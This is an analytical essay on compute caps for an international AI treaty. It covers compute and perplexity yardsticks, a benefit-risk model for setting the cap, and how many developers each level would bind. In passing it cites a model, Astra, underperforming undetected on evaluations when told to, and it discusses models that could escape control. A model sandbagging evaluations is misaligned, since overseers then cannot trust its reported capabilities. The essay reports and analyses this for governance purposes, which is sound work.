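AI may also speed up the search for better algorithms. Anthropic said in September that AI hadn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Diario TI reports that an independent review by METR has since found that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed over the past year, mostly through the use of its own AI. It also reports that Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. OpenAI now rates a newer version of Astra, GPT-6.2, as High in self-improvement. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He thinks a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training could come as soon as 2027. If it does, any fixed yearly rate, whether 3 or 60, would be a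 poor guide.

### Post-training and reasoning at run time

Developers can make a trained model much more capable with little extra compute. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more compute a model's original training would have needed to produce the same improvement on a benchmark. For most of the techniques they studied, it would have needed more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

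OpenAI and others used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The gains were so large that, for a time, the most capable frontier models were not necessarily those trained with the most compute. In 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about half a year earlier. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could improve a model more cheaply and quickly by expanding post-training than by building a larger base model.

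Transformer's 2024 article defended compute thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It suggested a threshold between GPT-4's training compute and the amount it expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 may well have used more than GPT-4, but a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by compute would have given more attention to GPT-4.5 than to GPT-5.

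OpenAI's loss figures fit this account. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

The episode may have been temporary. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon need large amounts for reinforcement learning too. In thezvi's view, pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A new method can let developers gain capability with relatively little compute for a year or two, which is a long time for a cap, before they scale up that method as well and compute matters again.

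Drafters can deal with part of the problem by counting post-training towards the cap, as Aguirre does and as Scher and colleagues do. But a cap on training compute doesn't cover the compute a model uses to answer questions. A user who lets a model reason for longer, or runs many copies on one problem, gets better results from the same training run. Astra's long attack on a browser is one example. A limit on running speed, like Aguirre's, does restrict this compute.

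### Learning from stronger models

Distillation can give a developer some of a stronger model's ability for much less than the cost of training that model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with answers and written-out reasoning from one of Google's reasoning models. They also made the model reason for longer at run time. On competition mathematics, it beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27%.

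The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, a cluster size that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. At the speed used in the earlier worked example, that is about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/400 of the level at which the draft's duties begin. This figure is somewhat misleading because the ability came from two models that took vastly more compute to train. Google's model generated the reasoning, and Alibaba's already had extensive mathematical knowledge. Aguirre's way of counting would add the compute of the model that supplied the outputs. An inspector would have trouble enforcing that rule, since outputs are ordinary text and a developer can collect them through a public chat service.

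A capability that first needed a record-breaking training run tends to be available soon afterwards to developers with much less compute, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to this speed compared with published research or developers finding the same methods on their own.

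### The case for and against compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In her view, the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and regulators who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open-weight model from 2023, which much smaller models outperformed within a year, including Meta's Llama 3 8B. By the formula 6 × N × D, training Falcon (180 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens) took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while training Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens) took about 7 × 10^23. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have blocked Falcon but allowed Llama 3 8B, the stronger model.

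Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise calls compute thresholds one of the best options currently available for identifying models that may be high-risk.

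The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and neither offers much support for a cap. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, but they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap would stop anyone from building it. Missing a dangerous model is also worse under a cap, because a state that relies on one may treat everything below it as safe, while a regulator using a filter can still examine a small model for other reasons. Evidence that is good enough to justify a reporting threshold is therefore not good enough to justify a ban at the same level of compute.

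Supporters can defend a cap even if compute doesn't closely track dangerous capability. Developers know how much compute a run will use before it starts, so they need not cross a FLOP limit by accident, as they easily could with a limit on capability. This matters to MIRI, which fears that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Compute also tracks the cost of a run. On this view, critics must show that some other measure is available before training. Hooker's proposals, which include thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index combining several measures of risk, are better suited to deciding which models regulators should examine than to deciding which ones developers may train.

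MIRI also argues that an agreement could make compute a better predictor of capability. The link between them weakens mostly because algorithms and data improve, and the draft's research restrictions are meant to slow that progress. Inspectors of the larger permitted runs would probably work from a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement and flag anything newer as a violation. MIRI calls the remaining uncertainty a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP, below which nobody inspects, isn't enough even with the results of later secret research.

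The cap itself would do little to stop that research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Developers could have made about half of them with no more compute than was used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Freezing algorithms would therefore mean controlling what researchers study and publish, which would be much harder than counting chips. The reply is correct that a freeze would tighten the link between compute and capability, but only if states could enforce it, and it would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce.

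### The yardsticks proposed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on AI development that don't count FLOP. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for American legislation, the last of which is pacing the frontier. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes the two methods he considers. A law could limit the compute companies devote to expanding AI capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models that reach a certain capability level without adequate safety measures. He prefers the limit on capability. Diario TI reports that he proposes no thresholds himself and would leave them to a qualified agency.

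The option Amodei passes over, a limit on all the compute a company spends on improving its models, is broader than the training-compute cap in the treaty drafts because it would also cover experiments. But his preference raises the problem that compute limits are meant to avoid. To block a training run because of what the model will be able to do, a regulator has to know that in advance. Amodei would require companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An assessment at that stage must rely on forecasts, which use scaling laws to predict the model's loss and then make an uncertain inference from loss to ability. The alternative is to test the model at intervals during training and stop when it gets too capable, which could work if abilities grow gradually and testers find them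 promptly.

Another of his principles would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The rule wouldn't freeze algorithms, but it would slow the use of better AI to improve them.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that these limits could move as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favours using perplexity, together with other evaluations, to measure progress towards the thresholds, according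 to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The logarithm of a model's perplexity is its loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki proposes shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they had met a specific safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI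 Safety Limits* notes that he names no first limit or date.

A limit on perplexity has a large advantage over a limit on FLOP because better algorithms don't loosen it. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP limit becomes ten times too loose. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency seem to drive much of the recent acceleration. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout training and stop when they reach the limit.

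Pachocki lists four weaknesses himself:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. As models approach it, progress will look slower, while each small gain will bring a larger leap in ability.

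The last weakness is a problem for negotiators because the scale is most compressed where they would need the most precise limit. Comparing companies may be easier to solve. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could compare the two directly only because it had access to OpenAI's data and splits text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that laboratories that split text differently could instead report the loss per byte.

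OpenAI's test data come from the company's internal code. A developer subject to a limit based on such data could leave most code out of pre-training, stay safely above the limit and teach the model to program afterwards. A treaty would need broad test data that the parties kept secret from developers and replaced regularly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of data.

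Amodei welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI, though he prefers thresholds set by capability. The table compares the measures as tools for setting an international limit.

| | Training compute | Perplexity | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer knows the figure | Before training | During pre-training | During training at the earliest, usually afterwards |
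| Effect of better algorithms | Missed | Captured, for pre-training | Captured |
| Effect of post-training | Only the compute spent on it | Mostly missed | Captured if testers draw it out |
| Effect of reasoning at run time | Missed | Missed | Captured if testers allow enough of it |
| What a foreign inspector needs | Records of chips and their use | The model, plus secret test data | The model, skilled testers and time |

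The last row matters most between rival states. The United States and China might let inspectors count each other's chips, but giving a rival's experts access to an unreleased model would be a much bigger concession. Compute is also the only one of these measures for which anyone has proposed a limit. A treaty could set a limit in FLOP for inspectors to enforce, and each state's own loss figures and capability tests could help decide when to change it.

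## Choosing a number when nobody knows where danger begins

Negotiators would have to choose a cap without knowing the danger onset, the smallest amount of training compute at which a given dangerous capability appears with the methods of a given date. Engineers have a similar problem when they choose the height of a flood wall. They can't know how high the next flood will be, but they can weigh the cost of a higher wall against the chance that water comes over a lower one. Treating a cap the same way shows which beliefs lead to which numbers, though it doesn't yield the right number.

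### Weighing benefit against risk

Let c be the cap in powers of ten, so that c = 24 means 10^24 FLOP. Let F(c) be the probability that danger onset lies at or below the cap, L the loss if developers cross the onset, and B the benefit of letting them use ten times more compute. If developers will train up to whatever the cap allows, its net benefit is:

W(c) = B × c − L × F(c)

Raising the cap by a small step always adds the same benefit. The risk it adds depends on how likely the onset is to lie within that step. That likelihood, per power of ten, is the probability density f(c). Raising the cap is worthwhile as long as B is greater than L × f(c), so a sensible cap sits where the two are equal:

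B = L × f(c)

Suppose, for illustration, that the onset follows a bell curve centred on 10^26 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. The chance that danger begins below 10^26 is then one half, and the chance that it begins between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^27 is about two-thirds. These numbers don't come from a published forecast. They reflect the view that danger begins close to the scale of recent large runs. The last column of the table also assumes that L is ten times B.

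| Cap | Chance that danger begins at or below it | Net benefit compared with a 10^24 cap, in units of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 2% | −0.3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9% | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 25% | −0.6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 50% | −2.1 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 75% | −3.6 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 91% | −4.2 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 99.6% | −3.0 |
| 10^33 FLOP | nearly 100% | −0.1 |

With these assumptions the equation has two solutions, at about 8 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP. The lower one is the sensible cap because it lies on the rising side of the density curve, where each further step is riskier than the last. The upper one lies beyond the median, where developers have already run about 92% of the risk and each further step adds little more. It is worse than a somewhat lower cap, which would avoid some of the danger, and a somewhat higher one, which would gain more of the benefit. Negotiators could settle near the upper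 solution without solving the equation, by agreeing on a cap that lets developers through the most dangerous range and then stops them.

The lower solution must also be better than having no cap. In the formula, benefits keep growing after the danger begins, so they eventually outweigh any fixed loss. If L is ten times B, this happens at runs of about 10^33 FLOP. If L is five times B, the best cap is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but having no cap is better if developers would otherwise exceed about 3 × 10^28. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal forecast on the forum LessWrong, projects runs of 2 × 10^28 by 2028. If L is less than about 3.8 times B, the equation has no solution and a cap is never worthwhile.

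Cyberattacks do damage but leave people able to go on using AI, so it makes sense to keep counting benefits after that kind of danger arrives. Extinction would end the benefits, so the condition becomes B × (1 − F(c)) = L × f(c). With a bell curve, this has only one solution and every higher cap is worse, so having no cap is never the best choice. The best cap in the example falls only slightly, from 8 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^23.

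The size of the loss matters more. Someone who thinks L is a hundred times B would set the cap near 10^22 FLOP. If the curve's centre is ten times higher, the best cap is also exactly ten times higher, so negotiators need some estimate of the centre.

### Published estimates of danger onset

The best-known attempt is *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much compute it would take to train AI that could transform the world as humans have. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, including the computation in one human lifetime and in all of animal evolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes this approach as the most mechanistically rigorous.

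*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recounts the basis for Cotra's lifetime guess: the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second. If each firing counts as one operation, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years. This equals MIRI's cap, the strictest anyone has proposed, so an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child could reach human level without exceeding it. Today's algorithms are far less efficient, since GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute and fell well short of a human in many ways.

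At the other extreme, the evolutionary guess extends the range to about 10^50 FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a central value of 10^36.5 FLOP from Cotra's report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Cotra's estimate assumes the methods of 2020. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, 10^36.5 FLOP in 2020 corresponds to about 4 × 10^33 now. All the proposed caps are less than a millionth of that, so on this estimate, adopting one would mean giving up a great deal to avoid a remote danger.

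Cotra forecast human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late, and that should worry negotiators. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's later measurements imply about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's revised version of the forecast, the date moved to 2030.

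That result can be converted into FLOP. Epoch's figures show actual training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, which would take runs from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 4 × 10^28 in 2030. This is a rough inference from a forecast date, and automated AI research might arrive with less compute. But the estimate is five powers of ten below 4 × 10^33. Algorithms improving threefold a year between now and 2030 would account for about two of those five, and Davidson's version also allows for AI speeding up its own development. Because better algorithms reduce the compute needed, any estimate of where danger begins has to come with a date.

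*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* defends Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's estimate, that averaging several guesses doesn't produce knowledge if none of them has a sound connection to the answer. It adds that estimating the compute required was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Astral Codex Ten is less critical because the most plausible guess, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, is close to the average, though it allows that this could have been luck. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the other main approach, which infers requirements from scaling laws, gives substantially different timelines. None of these methods can locate the onset of danger to within a few powers of ten, and the proposed caps are only three powers of ten apart.

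### What existing models add

Experience with existing models ought to narrow the range. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* roughly estimates that training the largest 2026 models, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. In the illustrative example, danger had a 77% chance of beginning below that level. No one has reported a superintelligence, so either the curve should shift toward higher compute or someone has missed the danger.

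How far it should move depends on how likely people would be to notice. Suppose developers have trained models at 10^27 FLOP and seen nothing of the danger in question, and let m be the chance that they would have missed it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that danger begins at or below 10^27 after all:

m × F / (m × F + 1 − F)

Before this evidence, F at 10^27, the probability that danger begins at or below that level, was 75%. If evaluators miss a danger one time in five (m = 20%), that probability falls to 37%, and the chance that danger begins at or below 10^24 falls from 9% to about 4.5%. With L at ten times B, the best cap then rises from 8 × 10^23 to about 8 × 10^24. If m is 10%, the best cap is 10^27, the frontier, which is about a hundredfold higher. Nobody knows the true rate, but Astra's ability to underperform undetected when told to is a reason not to assume that it is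 low.

Economists have studied a similar problem. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who draws on a resource, such as a forest or a fish stock, that collapses if it falls below an unknown level. Drawing the stock down to a new low brings income and, if the stock survives, shows that the tipping point is lower still, but it also risks collapse. Keeping the stock above its previous low adds no risk and teaches the manager nothing new. Similarly, a training run no larger than earlier runs would be safe, but only if it used the same methods. Some earlier studies that the paper reviews also allow for a delay between crossing the tipping point and the visible catastrophe. Such a delay would raise m, since a model could be able to do something catastrophic before anyone used it that way.

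### The margin for delay

A treaty takes time to negotiate and ratify. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it is proposed, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a cap that takes effect after t years behaves like a cap today of

cap × g^t

Training efficiency is usually estimated to improve threefold a year, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP that takes effect in two years would be equivalent to one of 9 × 10^24 today. In the illustrative example, that raises the chance that danger begins below the cap from 9% to about 24%. To keep the chance at 9%, negotiators would have to set the cap at about 10^23.

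The margin depends heavily on the rate. Aaron Scher's higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year would make a 10^24 cap act like one of 3 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 after two years, which puts the chance at 61% to 85%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the first developer to reach a new danger would have no one to copy. But the threefold figure may well be too low, because it leaves out post-training.

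Negotiators could write the cap as a schedule instead of a single number. For example, it could start at 10^24 FLOP on the day of signature and be divided by three each year until the treaty takes effect. A schedule would make explicit how quickly better algorithms are expected to weaken a fixed cap, and no party would gain an advantage by delaying ratification. Algorithms would keep weakening the cap after the treaty takes effect unless restrictions on research succeed. With threefold gains in efficiency each year and no restrictions, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP would have about a 48% chance of allowing a dangerous model four years after it was proposed.

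### Fog and a cliff

MIRI argues for a low cap without relying on any particular curve. It reasons that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, that a cap set too high would be very dangerous, and that current models already seem close to some dangerous abilities. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to "slam on the brakes". MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would leave a huge amount of value unused, but thinks the possible loss from one set too high is so much larger that uncertainty is a reason to set the cap lower.

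MIRI is right that uncertainty about a forecast doesn't justify carrying on as if the danger were small. Astral Codex Ten calls this common mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy and points out that when a forecast is unreliable, the danger may also be greater than forecast. Cotra's forecast, for example, put human-level AI too far in the future.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a cap. In the formula, more uncertainty spreads the same probability over more powers of ten, so even the riskiest tenfold increase in compute becomes less likely to cross the danger threshold. With the centre at 10^26 and L at ten times B, widening the standard deviation from 1.5 to 4 powers of ten means that no increase is risky enough to justify a cap. If L is a hundred times B, the same wide distribution produces a cap below 10^18 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a few minutes and which would be impossible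 to enforce. Deep uncertainty therefore leads to either no cap or an extremely low one, depending on how large L is relative to B.

MIRI's figure of 10^24 must therefore rest on more than ignorance, and it seems to rest on experience. Several capable models have been trained with four or five times that much compute, and MIRI considers them not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A cap just below them allows for the chance that MIRI is wrong about them and for some improvement in algorithms. This argument is stronger than the cliff argument because it depends on what people have observed.

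The cliff comparison also understates what a low cap would sacrifice, since a driver who brakes early loses only a few minutes. Scher and colleagues argue that the loss hardly matters if the chance of human extinction is even 10%. They point out that governments require strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

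The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to the opposite conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, developing it raises life expectancy whenever

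(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to a third, which is still more than three times the risk that Scher and colleagues consider intolerable. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, another calculation of this kind, also found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational.

Bostrom's result depends on counting only people alive now, and he says that including everyone who might live later would need a separate analysis. Counting future generations makes extinction a vastly larger loss, and Bostrom showed in earlier work that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk. His calculation also compares launching superintelligence with never having it, whereas MIRI proposes to build it later. When he allows for safety improving over time, waiting some years is best in most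 of his cases, and the best wait is longer when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress.

His argument also exposes a weakness in the formula, which assumes a steady benefit B for each tenfold increase in compute and so omits any large benefit that comes only past the point of danger. Superintelligence would bring both the danger and such a benefit. MIRI and Bostrom could agree on every value of F and still choose very different caps, because they disagree about how good superintelligence would be if it went well, and about whether the people who would die waiting for it count for more than the people who would never be born.

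### Waiting and stopping later

A less radical objection is that a cap may become necessary but should wait, because each larger model provides information about where the danger lies. The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by doing, in which people scale up a technology and watch what happens, from learning by waiting, in which they come to understand it over time at the same scale. A cap stops only the first. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), they judge with hindsight that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt was premature, since more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal.

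Bostrom adds that safety researchers learn most once they have the system that worries them. His calculations assume weeks or months of very rapid safety progress at that point, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. On those assumptions, developers should often move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing earlier would miss the best time to learn. If nothing terrible happened, an early pause might also discredit its supporters and make governments less willing to pause when it mattered.

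Scher and colleagues reply that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because stopping afterwards is much harder. Governments can limit training by controlling large clusters. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe just by running, they must also control how people use their chips, which requires far more intrusive inspection. Control is harder still if the model can do AI research, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Waiting also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities, so a later agreement would be harder to verify. And since nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, governments cannot count on stopping just short of it.

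The reply is strong for models that could escape control or be stolen. Bostrom's plan needs a developer that can keep a dangerous system secure and unreleased for months while studying it, and competitors that do the same or agree not to overtake it. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems will be controllable enough for that. The reply is weaker for dangers that appear gradually, with warning signs at each stage. Evaluators can learn a lot there from the next model at modest risk, and the number that matters is again m, the chance that they would miss the signs.

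Training a larger model cannot be undone if it proves dangerous, whereas a developer that holds back can still train it later if the evidence is reassuring. This is a reason to stop early whatever one believes about superintelligence. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this advantage the option value of restraint. The drawback is that if the technology turns out to be safe, society will have gone without its benefits in the meantime.

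### A number that can change

If negotiators can change the cap later, they don't have to find the right number at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo give a formal argument for an adjustable cap. They assume that a technology is either good or bad, that no one can scale it back down, and that the firm developing it values the gains more, or minds the harms less, than society does. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself by each date, given the information it has, and sets that level as the ceiling. The firm can choose any level up to the ceiling, which shifts as evidence arrives. In this model, no other rule gives society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm privately knows. If the firm goes slower than the ceiling allows, it does so because it expects to gain, and society then gains too.

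Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result in a model with only learning by doing, where the best rule is a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota. Both results support a hard limit but don't show where to set it, and the regulator still has to supply its own beliefs about the danger. The models also assume one regulator and one firm, but under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to approve a lasting change, and they might read the same evidence differently.

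If negotiators can review the cap and raise it after a few years, a low cap loses only the benefits from those years. Crossing the onset still causes the whole loss L, and lowering the cap later may not undo it. In the formula, B shrinks and L doesn't, so the best cap is lower than it would be if the cap were permanent. In the original example, cutting B to a tenth lowers the best cap from 8 × 10^23 to about 10^22.

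This argument gives only limited support to MIRI's draft, which is meant to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades, because over decades B is large again. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has solved its problems reliably for years, and after states have built strong controls on misuse. Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, and that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that developers would make a sudden leap when it ended. Research restrictions might prevent the algorithmic part of that leap, but the chips would need their own limits or a gradual release.

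Delay is worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how productive safety research would have to be for a regulator to keep two promises: that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below about 1%, and that no advance will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. The figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the regulator has 30 months in all. The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research must halve the risk nearly six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this would take at least 17.2 months with all of a company's compute devoted to it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

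Gan's proposed policy puts all compute into safety research first, then follows the normal course of development. A company's computing capacity quadruples in a year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow the same path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for safety. When safety research is just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose about 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

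Gan's ceiling limits risk directly, while a FLOP cap limits the size of training runs. The FLOP cap is easier to enforce because regulators can count chips but can only estimate risk. However, a fixed cap becomes too strict as safety knowledge grows and too loose as algorithms improve. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

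## How many developers and facilities each level would bind

The level of the cap also determines which developers it binds and how many facilities inspectors have to find. In 2017 DeepMind trained the first two models above 10^23 FLOP, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and Epoch AI found no others until 2020. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A cap of 10^23 FLOP would have bound one company in 2017 and would bind hundreds of projects worldwide today.

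### From 10^27 down to 10^23

Every figure in the table is an estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the model counts for the end of 2026, with 90% ranges in brackets. The costs and chip numbers follow the earlier worked example for a 100-day run, a length Epoch considers typical of recent record-sized runs.

The last column is a crude proxy for the number of sites that could host such a run. It shows how many clusters of the required size could be built from 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped that much computing capacity in Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

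| Level | Models above it | Who trained them | Rental cost | H100s for 100 days | Clusters that 2 million H100-equivalents would fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | End of 2026: 2 (0 to 5), forecast | Probably a few US companies | $1 billion | 116,000 | 17 |
| 10^26 FLOP | July 2025: 3. End of 2026: 24 (12 to 38), forecast | In July 2025, two US companies | $100 million | 11,600 | 170 |
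| 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025: 33. End of 2026: 77 (51 to 119), forecast | In mid-2025, 12 developers in 4 countries | $10 million | 1,160 | 1,700 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Mid-2025: about 55 or more, inferred | At least 16 developers in 5 countries | $1 million | 116 | 17,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | May 2025: at least 324 | Probably well over 30 developers, mostly in the US and China | $100,000 | 12 | 170,000 |

It isn't certain that anyone has exceeded 10^27. The informal forecast mentioned earlier put the largest 2026 models slightly above it, which fits Kumar and Manning's median of two. The three models above 10^26 in July 2025 were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative.

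At 10^25 the group is more varied. Of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, seven are American and three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu). The others are the French company Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. American developers trained 26 of the 33 models.

There is no complete public count of models above 10^24, but Epoch's list allows a rough estimate. Besides the 33 models, it includes 22 that are probably under 10^25 but too close or too poorly documented to rule out. Nearly all of those must be above 10^24, which brings the total to about 55. The true number is higher because Epoch wasn't looking for models well below 10^25. A cap at 10^24 would also bind at least DeepSeek, Alibaba and 01.AI in China, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which made Falcon 180B.

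A cap at 10^23 FLOP would also bind developers in other fields. Above 10^25, Epoch AI found only language models and video generators, and no image, biology, audio or game-playing models. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which starts at 10^23, also includes models for robotics and biological sequences. Almost half of the models in it were open-weight, and most of those had taken between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. A cap at 10^23 would therefore stop most of the developers who publish their models, while a cap at 10^24 would have spared most of them when Epoch made the count.

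Europe gives some idea of how many companies are involved at that level. Under EU guidelines, a model with general uses starts to count as a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about them, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies that had complied got no letter, so the total is presumably larger, although some recipients may have built on other companies' models.

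### How the counts are made

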